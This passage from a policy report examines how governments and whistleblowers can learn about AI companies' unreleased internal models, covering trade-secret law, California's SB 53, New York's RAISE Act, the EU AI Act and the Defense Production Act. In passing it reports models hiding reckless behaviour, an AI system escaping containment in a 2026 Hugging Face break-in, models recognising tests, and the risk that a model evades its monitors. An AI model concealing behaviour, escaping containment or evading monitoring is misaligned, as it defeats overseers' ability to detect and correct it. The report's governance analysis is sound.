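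Senator Charles Grassley also took up the complaint, asking Altman how many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023 and whether OpenAI had granted it (Grassley 2024). Requiring permission is a problem because the company learns who intends to report it and can refuse.

### A secret that breaks no law

Suppose an engineer discovers that her company's AI has tripled the speed of its research, and that nobody outside the company knows. She thinks this is dangerous and considers telling a regulator, a legislator or a newspaper. The company has broken no law. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found in 2026 that US federal and state law requires companies to disclose very little to the public about automating AI research.

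She would first need to know whether the speed-up is a trade secret. It probably is, because rivals could use the information to plan their own investment and the company has tried to conceal it. If it isn't, her confidentiality agreement may still cover it.

In the United States she could invoke an immunity that Congress added in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. PolicyRisk's *Exceptions to prohibitions* notes that people can also include a secret in a court filing under seal and use it in a lawsuit over retaliation. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot claim extra damages or legal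 fees from an employee they failed to notify.

The engineer needs only to suspect a violation. If her company had told investors that its research was proceeding at the usual pace, she could report this to the SEC as possible fraud. But if the company has said nothing, she has no violation to report, and the immunity does not protect her even if she tells only one official in confidence. The immunity never covers disclosures to a newspaper, so it does not protect the more than two dozen people who spoke anonymously to Axios in November 2026, insofar as they revealed trade secrets. A person who makes such a disclosure is more likely to be sued or fired than prosecuted. Theft of a trade secret carries up to ten years in prison, but prosecutors must prove an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and a public warning would rarely fit that description.

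The European Union's trade secrets directive gives her broader grounds for a defence. The European Commission gave whistleblowers little attention in its first draft, according to Abazi (2016), and the European Parliament pushed for wider exceptions. Under the final Article 5, as EUR-Lex summarises it, a court must dismiss a company's claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct can be lawful, but a faster research programme is not obviously misconduct. The preamble also allows judges to excuse a person who had every reason to believe in good faith that she met the test.

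Article 5 also protects freedom of expression, which may help her more. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), an employee of the accounting firm PwC had given a journalist clients' tax returns that revealed lawful tax arrangements, and Luxembourg's courts had fined him 1,000 euros. The European Court of Human Rights held that the fine violated his freedom of expression, because whistleblowers can deserve protection when they reveal lawful practices that are a matter of serious public debate. The court also weighed the harm to PwC, so the engineer could not count on the same result, but she could make this argument, which she could not do under the American immunity.

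### The breathalyser case

English judges have gone furthest in protecting the disclosure of lawful secrets, and they did it gradually. In *Gartside v Outram* (1856), a firm of wool brokers tried to stop a former clerk from revealing its business dealings, which he said included defrauding customers. The judge held that there is "no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", so an employer cannot bind anyone to hide a fraud. In 1967 the Court of Appeal extended this exception to other misconduct that the public ought to know about, in a case about a laundry company's alleged price-fixing.

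*Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984) established that publishing confidential information can be justified even when the company has done nothing wrong. Lion made a breathalyser that British police used to test drivers. Two former Lion technicians gave the *Daily Express* internal documents that cast doubt on the machine's accuracy, and Lion sought an order to stop publication. The Court of Appeal let the newspaper publish, although nobody had shown wrongdoing by Lion, because an inaccurate machine could lead to the conviction of innocent drivers. The judges were ruling at a preliminary stage and did not decide whether the machine was unreliable. They also made clear that they were not giving employees a general licence to leak.

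Under this ruling the engineer could defend herself without accusing her company of anything. But the danger in the breathalyser case was specific, since drivers faced conviction based on the machine's readings, and people could challenge those readings in court. A speed-up in research endangers nobody in particular. Her case would be stronger if she also knew that her company's safety checks were failing to keep up. A judge would also ask whether it would have been better to tell a regulator than a newspaper. In Lion's case the technicians had more reason to go to the press because the Home Office had approved the machine.

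The defence matters for AI because Google DeepMind is based in London. An engineer at a Californian company would usually be subject to American law, so a British precedent would help her little. A 1998 statute also protects British workers from dismissal for reporting what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no law is being broken. Under the statute, disclosure to the press is much harder to justify than a report to a regulator.

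### Laws written for AI staff

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers as well as imposing reporting duties on companies. A developer may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the Act. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports, which directly addresses agreements like OpenAI's. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company and keep them informed about its response.

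The protection covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who makes training faster may not qualify. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. IFP thinks the law could apply to automated research if an employee reasonably believes that it creates such a danger. That is true, but the engineer would need to know more than the speed of the research to have a reasonable belief.

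The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects staff who report a breach to the authorities and, in some circumstances, those who go public, for example if they have reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. It allows them to disclose trade secrets where necessary. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them. The engineer could try to use this provision, but the AI Act does not limit how fast a company may do research, so she would have to connect the speed-up to one of the Act's duties.

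The main federal proposal in the United States, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would cover dangers that break no law. It defines an "AI violation" to include any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could report a violation to a regulator, the attorney general, any member of Congress or a supervisor. Anyone who lost a job for doing so could get it back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The bill does not cover reports to the press.

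However, the bill forbids retaliation only for a "lawful act" of providing information, and it does not amend the trade secret immunity, which still requires a suspected violation of law. A company could argue that an engineer who revealed a lawful speed-up to a senator broke trade secret law, and so did not act lawfully. A court might reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to the dangers the bill describes.

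Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. Twenty-two groups have since written to the chairman of the responsible committee to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill had not left that committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reported on 26 November that the House version had not reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill. Both versions will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

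The table shows roughly where the engineer would stand if she revealed the speed-up and knew of no broken law.

| Law | Tells a regulator | Tells a legislator | Tells a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade secret immunity | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU trade secret exceptions | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable, if the public interest outweighs the harm |
| English public-interest defence | Good chance if the danger is serious | Good chance if the danger is serious | Possible, but she must justify going to the press |
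| California's SB 53 | Only certain staff, and only for catastrophic risk | Doubtful for Congress, no for state legislators | Not protected |
| Federal bill, not yet law | Protected from retaliation if the danger is substantial and specific | The same, for members of Congress | Not protected |

### How wide the exception should be

Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argued for the American immunity before Congress adopted it, and set out his argument in *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017). Courts had long recognised that companies should not use confidentiality to hide crimes, but the exception was so vague that an employee could not know beforehand whether it would protect her. Broad confidentiality agreements therefore deterred people from reporting even serious fraud. Menell pointed out that the government relies on insiders to detect fraud against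 it, and that a secret can go to a lawyer or an official without reaching competitors. A clear right to report in confidence would therefore help to enforce the law with little harm to honest companies.

Menell wrote about illegal conduct, but his point about the harm of disclosure applies equally to lawful secrets. Telling a regulator in confidence that a company's research has tripled in speed does no more damage to its commercial position than reporting a fraud the same way. His reasoning therefore supports a broader exception than the one Congress passed, at least for confidential reports about serious dangers.

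Employers want a narrow exception because a secret loses its value permanently once it gets out. The EU directive's preamble accepts that theft and breaches of confidence, including by insiders, can deprive companies of the returns from being first with an invention. Even so, German employers' federations complained in BDI's *Trade secrets* (2016) that Article 5 protected informants too strongly. An employee may know only some of the facts and mistake a well-managed risk for a scandal. If the law protects her whenever she acts in good faith, the company is left with the damage from her mistake. Companies might also respond by telling fewer employees about sensitive work, leaving fewer people able to notice a problem. A leak meant for voters can also inform a hostile government, as publishing Fermi's carbon measurement would have done.

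These are good reasons not to protect every leak to the press, and they explain why a court should look closely at what the employee published and whether she tried anything else first. They are much weaker reasons not to protect a confidential report to an official, who can check it before acting. But the recipient has to be competent and independent, and a department that buys the company's models may not be.

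The right to reveal a secret also depends on someone being brave enough to use it. Even with full legal protection, an engineer who reports her employer may struggle to find another job in an industry with few large companies. She must first decide, on her own, that a lawful secret is dangerous enough to reveal. Lawmakers can spare her much of that judgement by requiring companies to report such facts themselves. IFP describes a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports about internal models able to materially accelerate AI research without prompting. If it became law and her company hid such a model, the engineer would be reporting a suspected violation, which the 2016 immunity already covers.

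## California's SB 53 and the reporting of internal AI use

California already requires the largest AI companies to report some facts that outsiders would otherwise learn only if an employee risked revealing them. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect the following January. It requires large developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, and the state keeps those reports confidential. For AI developers, SB 53 is the nearest thing so far to the public decision about secrecy that Dennis Thompson's standard calls for.

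### Who must report, and what they publish

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Act can therefore cover a company while its model is still in training and nobody outside can use it. But only large frontier developers must regularly report on internal use, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

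The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* criticises the computing threshold because it will miss equally powerful models trained with less computing power. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The revenue threshold could matter more for secrecy. A company that raised billions from investors, sold almost nothing and kept its only model in-house would not have to send the state summaries of internal use, because investment is not revenue. Outsiders would probably know less about such a company than about any of its rivals.

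Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it responds. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's own oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". Each company writes its own framework, but the Act requires the company to follow it. If the company makes a material change, including one that weakens its commitments, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

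Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that only its own staff and invited testers use.

A developer may redact anything it publishes under the Act where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In Pozen's terms, this makes the secret shallower, because readers learn that something is missing and roughly why. But the Act gives officials no right to inspect the unredacted text, so anyone who doubted a redaction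 would need investigative powers from other laws.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Under this rule, a company may stay silent about a dangerous model but may not deny a danger it knows about. A false statement about the pace of its research would break the rule only if it misled people about catastrophic risk.

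### The summaries sent to the state

The clause of SB 53 that applies most directly to unreleased models requires each large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

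The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts summaries of internal use, incident reports and employees' reports from the state's public records law. The legislature's stated reason was that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and it did not mention trade secrets there. A separate clause lets the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The summaries are not listed in that clause, so a legislator who asked to read one could not rely on it.

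According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments to SB 53 removed the assessments of internal use from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The Act was already in force when Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's filings are confidential, so outsiders can work out only what the law required. If Anthropic's 24-hour review beforehand assessed catastrophic risk, the company had to send the state a summary, but not immediately. If Anthropic filed at the end of each calendar quarter, the state would have received the summary five weeks after staff began using the model and a week before the public announcement. If it had filed just before 24 February, the next summary might not have been due until late May, nearly seven weeks after the announcement.

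The Act did not require Anthropic to tell the public about the model until the company shared it with partners on 7 April, which probably counted as deployment. Publishing a system card would have met the requirement, since a system card can serve as the transparency report. The requirement would never have applied if Anthropic had kept the model entirely inside the company.

| Fact about an unreleased model | What the state must be told | What the public must be told |
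|---|---|---|
| The company's assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | A summary, usually every three months | Nothing about the particular model |
| The test results behind that assessment | Only what the company puts in the summary | A summary, if the company deploys the model |
| An incident in which the model deceived the company | A report within 15 days, if the incident shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Nothing directly |
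| How much the model speeds up research | Nothing | Nothing |
| The share of computing power that goes to internal use | Nothing | Nothing |

A company might mention its research speed when it assesses catastrophic risk, but it need not, so the Act would not reliably expose concealed acceleration.

What gets reported also depends on how the company interprets the Act. A model causes a reportable incident if it deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk. Early versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview seemed to hide their reckless behaviour a few times. Anthropic would have been the first to judge whether this demonstrated such a risk. If the company decided that it did not, officials would have had no report to assess.

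The quarterly schedule is also a problem, because a model can go from first internal use to public release between two summaries. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites a METR report on February and March 2026, which estimated that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The summaries are more useful for models that companies keep internal for longer.

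### Incidents and the first year

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Besides deception by a model, the Act counts three kinds of event as critical: the theft or misuse of a model's weights that injures or kills someone, a loss of control over a model that does the same, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk.

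The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was an early test of these definitions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told KQED that it was "the first very big example" of an AI system breaking out of the environment meant to contain it. But California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was presumably far below the billion dollars that would make it catastrophic under the Act. The escape might have fallen under the deception clause, but only if it demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk.

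The public therefore learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. Mission Local reports that eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Newsom at the time, calling the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical".

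Positions have shifted since the attack. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and emergency measures (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). The legislature would still have to enact them.

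Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. Each penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue and far less for the leading companies. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act sets no penalty for those that fail to do so.

No lawsuit or penalty under the Act seems to have become public by late November 2026. This is weak evidence that companies have complied, because outsiders can't see whether a developer filed its summaries.

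### Internal use in New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, treats internal use almost exactly as SB 53 does. Kwon and Casper found that both laws require companies to have frameworks that cover internal use and to send the state confidential quarterly summaries. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can decide when it has moved from experimenting with a model to relying on it.

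The two laws differ mainly in their details. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. New York officials can use the register to see which companies to ask, whereas California has to work out which companies its law covers. But the New York law covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Kwon and Casper were writing in January 2026, before New York finalised the Act, so some of these details may have changed. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

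According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Kwon and Casper's comparison does not include the Illinois law, SB 315.

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers models that a developer uses only internally, and sets out the arguments on each side. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, including for its own use. For general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, it refers only to placing them on the market. It also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

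Pistillo's most persuasive argument for coverage relies on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble. Under the recital, if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. A model needs tools, permissions and computing power to run experiments inside a company, and adding these turns it into a system, so most serious internal use would qualify. However, the recital exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research assistant fits this exemption, although the argument would be weak if the assistant was helping to build the next commercial model.

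Kwon and Casper also think that most internal models would be covered. But they rely on an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, so their agreement adds little independent support.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they comply with the Act. A signatory must give regulators a detailed report when it places a model on the market, including how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive much less about a model that never leaves the company, mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. But if Recital 97 works as Pistillo suggests, an internal model would count as placed on the market, and a signatory would have to submit the detailed report for it too. The EU could therefore have the strictest or the weakest of the three sets of rules on internal use, depending on how regulators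 and courts interpret that recital.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are internal models covered? | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers with models in the state | Probably, but untested |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Confidential summary every three months | Safety framework, and a detailed model report if the model counts as placed on the market |
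| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Registration of developers | No | Yes | Not compared |

None of these rules works well for a model that changes gradually. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then adjusts it daily and connects it to more tools throughout February. By March the model may have very different abilities, but the company could have classed each change as too small to report. The EU's Code calls for an update when a model gains new tools or uses more computing power. This is more sensitive than a fixed schedule, but the company still judges whether the change is significant.

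### What developers could be asked to report

SB 53 requires a summary but barely specifies its contents. Charnock and colleagues have made the most detailed suggestions. They sort possible disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weigh the risks of each.

For capabilities, a company would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of its internal computing power they use. From this, a competitor could learn long before release that the company had started a major training run. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first, publishing after a short delay, and replacing raw figures for computing power with general or rescaled ones. The test scores may become less useful because the best models are close to the maximum score on some of the tests.

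Information about usage would include the tasks that a company gives its models, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Reporting this could expose a company's working methods or embarrass it. General descriptions would protect the methods from rivals, but as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, nothing can remove the risk that regulators find the practices worrying. That risk isn't a good reason for secrecy, since regulators ask for the information in order to find such practices.

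Companies have the strongest case for confidentiality when it covers the details of their safety measures. An attacker who knew how a company monitors its models could try to evade the monitoring, and so might a model working against its developer. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the methods that shape a model's behaviour, which are usually safe to describe, from the safeguards that catch violations, whose details they would keep out of public reports.

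Governance covers which uses a company forbids, who has access to its strongest models and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Disclosing this information carries subtler risks. A company that has to publish its weaknesses may stop looking for them, and one that sees weaker practices elsewhere may decide that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues think confidential reviews would reduce the first problem. The second is harder to avoid because it comes from comparing companies, and the same comparisons put pressure on those with the worst practices.

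If companies could answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would put these first:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- In which important areas do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safety measures apply to its internal models?
- What proportion of changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

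Under the proposal, companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if the way they use their models changes significantly. It relies on regular reports rather than system cards because companies publish system cards when they release models, so the cards give little information about a model that does research for years without going on sale. The proposal is not law, but companies could follow it voluntarily, and California could ask for the same information under SB 53.

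Kwon and Casper compare ways to decide which internal systems companies should have to report. A law could look at what a system does, such as whether the company depends on its work or has given it access to sensitive infrastructure. This targets the right systems, but officials would have to rely on the company's description of them. A law could instead require a report once a company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model internally. This would be easier to check, though it might miss a dangerous model or catch a harmless one. The computing threshold seems more promising for research automation, because a company that wanted a large speed-up would need to run many copies of its model.

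In Washington, the October proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation would add the duty to report on AI-driven research, which SB 53 lacks, but it has no legal force. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the Department of Energy access to a developer's code, training data and model weights on request. Federal officials would see much more than California's do, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper add that the bill's main sanction blocks the release of a model, so it would have little effect on a company that never meant to release one. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and, like the whistleblower bill, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

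SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract exception could matter a great deal, because a national security agency might want a developer to keep a model secret from everyone else, including California. State officials would then know less about the models that are most useful to the federal government.

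SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident reports in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. But Congress might not adopt rules that strict. If a federal law displaced state rules without preserving the reports on internal use, officials would lose the little information they now receive.

### Is it enough to tell the state in confidence?

A confidential report can partly meet the public's claim to information. If officials learn that a model can break into hospital networks, for example, they can warn the hospitals or press the company to help them.

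Voters also need to be able to judge what officials do with such a warning, but SB 53 gives them very little information. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report does not have to cover the summaries of internal use. If a summary contained a warning about a dangerous model and the office ignored it, the public might never learn about the warning.

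California could correct much of this without revealing any company's methods. The office could publish which companies had filed and when, and how many of the summaries concerned models more capable than any on sale. A committee of legislators could read the summaries in private. Because only a few companies file, even an anonymous total might identify one of them, but rivals would gain little, since they already assume that the leading developers have stronger unreleased models.

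People outside California have less protection, though the same models may affect them. They cannot vote out the governor, and the state may share incident reports with the federal government but is not required to. For them, a summary sent to Sacramento is a little like the letters the East India Company sent to British ministers, because it informs officials they did not choose.

### When officials can't judge what they are told

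Burke's committee found that Members of Parliament had received information about India and stopped trying to understand it. An emergency agency could easily have the same trouble understanding a technical assessment of an AI model. Kwon and Casper note that the summaries need not include the test data, methods or incident logs, so officials have to accept the company's own account.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies have only weak incentives to mislead regulators, because others can later use their published frameworks against them. This is a fair point about lies that later events expose, but it is less reassuring about accurate summaries that give officials almost no information, which break no rule. The Reason Foundation makes a similar criticism from the opposite political direction, warning that companies may file quarterly summaries as a formality unless the state analyses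 them.

Officials can use some information without much expertise. If a company reported that experts had reviewed 90 per cent of the changes to its training process in one quarter and 40 per cent in the next, anyone could see the drop and ask why. Scores on tests for deception are much harder to interpret, partly because some models recognise when they are being tested. This is one reason to put the plain figures that Charnock and colleagues suggest near the front of every summary.

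Even a report that nobody understands has some value, because it records when the state received the information, and a court or legislature can later ask what officials did with it. But the company can also tell its critics that the state saw its assessment and raised no objection, even though the office may have said nothing because it could not judge the assessment.

Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. They accept that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests that the office is hiring people who can understand what companies send it. But another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI, so the state is competing for expertise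 with the companies it oversees.

Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators could demand the underlying data, set criteria for an adequate risk assessment, and follow fixed procedures when a company reports certain capabilities. Secrecy need not prevent this, since banking, nuclear and medicines regulators already handle confidential technical information. The fixed procedures would probably help officials most, because they could require an outside expert review whenever a summary described a model able to automate research. The Act requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but for summaries of internal use, the office only has to provide a way to submit them and keep them safe.

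## The 2023 US reporting order and the powers that remain

California's emergency office has to wait for each company's summary. For almost fifteen months, a federal rule applied earlier, to training runs that companies had only planned. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Department of Commerce to collect this information, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Officials can still demand information from an AI company in several ways. Most of these powers are older than the AI industry, and they work much better once someone outside the company has noticed a problem.

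### A wartime supply law

A president has no general power to make companies file reports, so Biden needed a statute. He chose the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry towards military needs. Its best-known provisions let the president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders and pay for new production. A less prominent provision, quoted in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), lets him obtain reports from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect their records and premises, where he thinks this necessary to administer the Act. He can also use this power to study whether American industry can support the national defence.

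The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, finding software flaws or copying itself. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

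Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the figure California later adopted. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The duty also covered any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast enough connections and could theoretically perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. At that speed, training a model at the main threshold would take between eleven and twelve days. Real clusters fall well short of their theoretical maximum, but the owner of a reportable cluster could still have trained a reportable model within a couple of months.

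Commerce sent a compulsory survey to the leading developers on 26 January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security, which already surveyed defence suppliers, proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have reported what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. According to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the draft also raised the networking threshold for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits a second.

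The six-month look-ahead was the most useful part of the draft rule for detecting secret models. Officials would have known that a large training run was coming and could have asked about the resulting model even if the company never sold it. Under SB 53, by contrast, a company reports its own assessment of the risks, and the state may learn of a model only after employees have been using it for weeks. If the draft rule had been in force in 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded its threshold, Commerce would probably have known about the model before Anthropic's staff began using it in February 2026.

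The public would have learned nothing from the reports required by the draft, because the Act keeps them confidential. The draft also had no question about how much a company's own AI was speeding up its research, although the bureau could have asked this in its follow-up questions.

### Was it a proper use of the Act?

A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets, drew attention to the Cold War origins of the law behind the order's testing and reporting rules. The main objection is that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies of things like steel and ammunition, not to regulate the safety of commercial products. If an AI company must report its safety tests because the armed forces might one day use its models, a president could probably treat almost any important industry the same way. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has also been suspicious of agencies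 that find sweeping new powers in old statutes.

Commerce reasonably replied that makers of aircraft, intelligence equipment and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many companies could supply it, whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and the bureau had long used the same power to survey other industries.

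The legal case for required reporting is strongest for a single survey of the industry's capacity and for questions about security against theft. It is weaker for an indefinite series of quarterly reports on safety testing, which looks more like regulation. No court ever ruled on the question. The law firm Hinckley Allen's briefing *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* notes that Commerce expected the rule to affect only a small number of wealthy technology companies. Those companies had little reason to publicly fight a requirement they could meet by filling in a form.

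### Revocation, and an Act about to expire

Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's order, ending the reporting duty. A reporting rule that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as presidents want it, because a president can revoke the order alone, while a legislature must debate and vote to repeal a statute.

Trump did not change the Act, and has used it to support energy and mineral production. He or a successor could therefore send AI companies another survey without new legislation, provided the Act is still in force. Most of the Act is temporary, and *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) does not list the information power among the few permanent provisions. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) counts at least 53 reauthorisations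 since 1950 and two lapses in the past forty years, the latest in October and November 2025.

Trump signed the latest extension in early September 2026 as part of a stopgap spending law. The bill's text, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. A committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April, but the Senate had no matching bill in August. Either fine would be small for a frontier developer, though a person who refuses to provide information can also go to prison for up to a year.

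### Six ways to ask

The table sets the Act's information power beside five others that a government could use to learn about an undisclosed capability.

| Power | Who may use it | What triggers it | Who sees the answer | How a company can resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act survey | The president, usually through Commerce | A need connected with national defence | Officials, in confidence | Argue in court that the questions go beyond defence |
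| Congressional subpoena | A committee, so in practice the majority party | An inquiry into something Congress could legislate on | Members and their staff, and anyone else if they publish it | Bargain, delay, or risk a contempt vote |
| Federal Trade Commission special report | The commissioners, by vote | Their decision to ask | Commission staff, and Congress if it asks | Refuse, and fight the order in court |
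| Securities disclosure | The Securities and Exchange Commission, and shareholders who sue | Facts that matter to investors, or a misleading statement | Everyone | Say nothing, or argue that the fact is immaterial |
| Procurement condition | Any agency that buys from the company | The company wants the contract | The agency | Turn the contract down |
| EU information request | The European Commission | A need to check compliance with the AI Act | Commission officials, in confidence | Go to the EU courts, or argue that the Act does not cover the model |

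A congressional committee can subpoena a company's documents or an executive's testimony, and trade secrecy is not a legal excuse for refusing. But most members cannot issue a subpoena on their own. In 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal could only request Starshield records from SpaceX by letter, because his party was in the minority. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that they plan to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

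A determined company can still delay for a long time. If it refuses to comply with a subpoena, the full chamber has to vote for contempt, and a criminal case then depends on the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The Senate can also sue. In October 2015 one of its subcommittees subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, and a judge did not order him to comply until the following August. If the length of tasks that a developer's best model could handle doubled every four months, it would grow nearly sixfold during such a delay.

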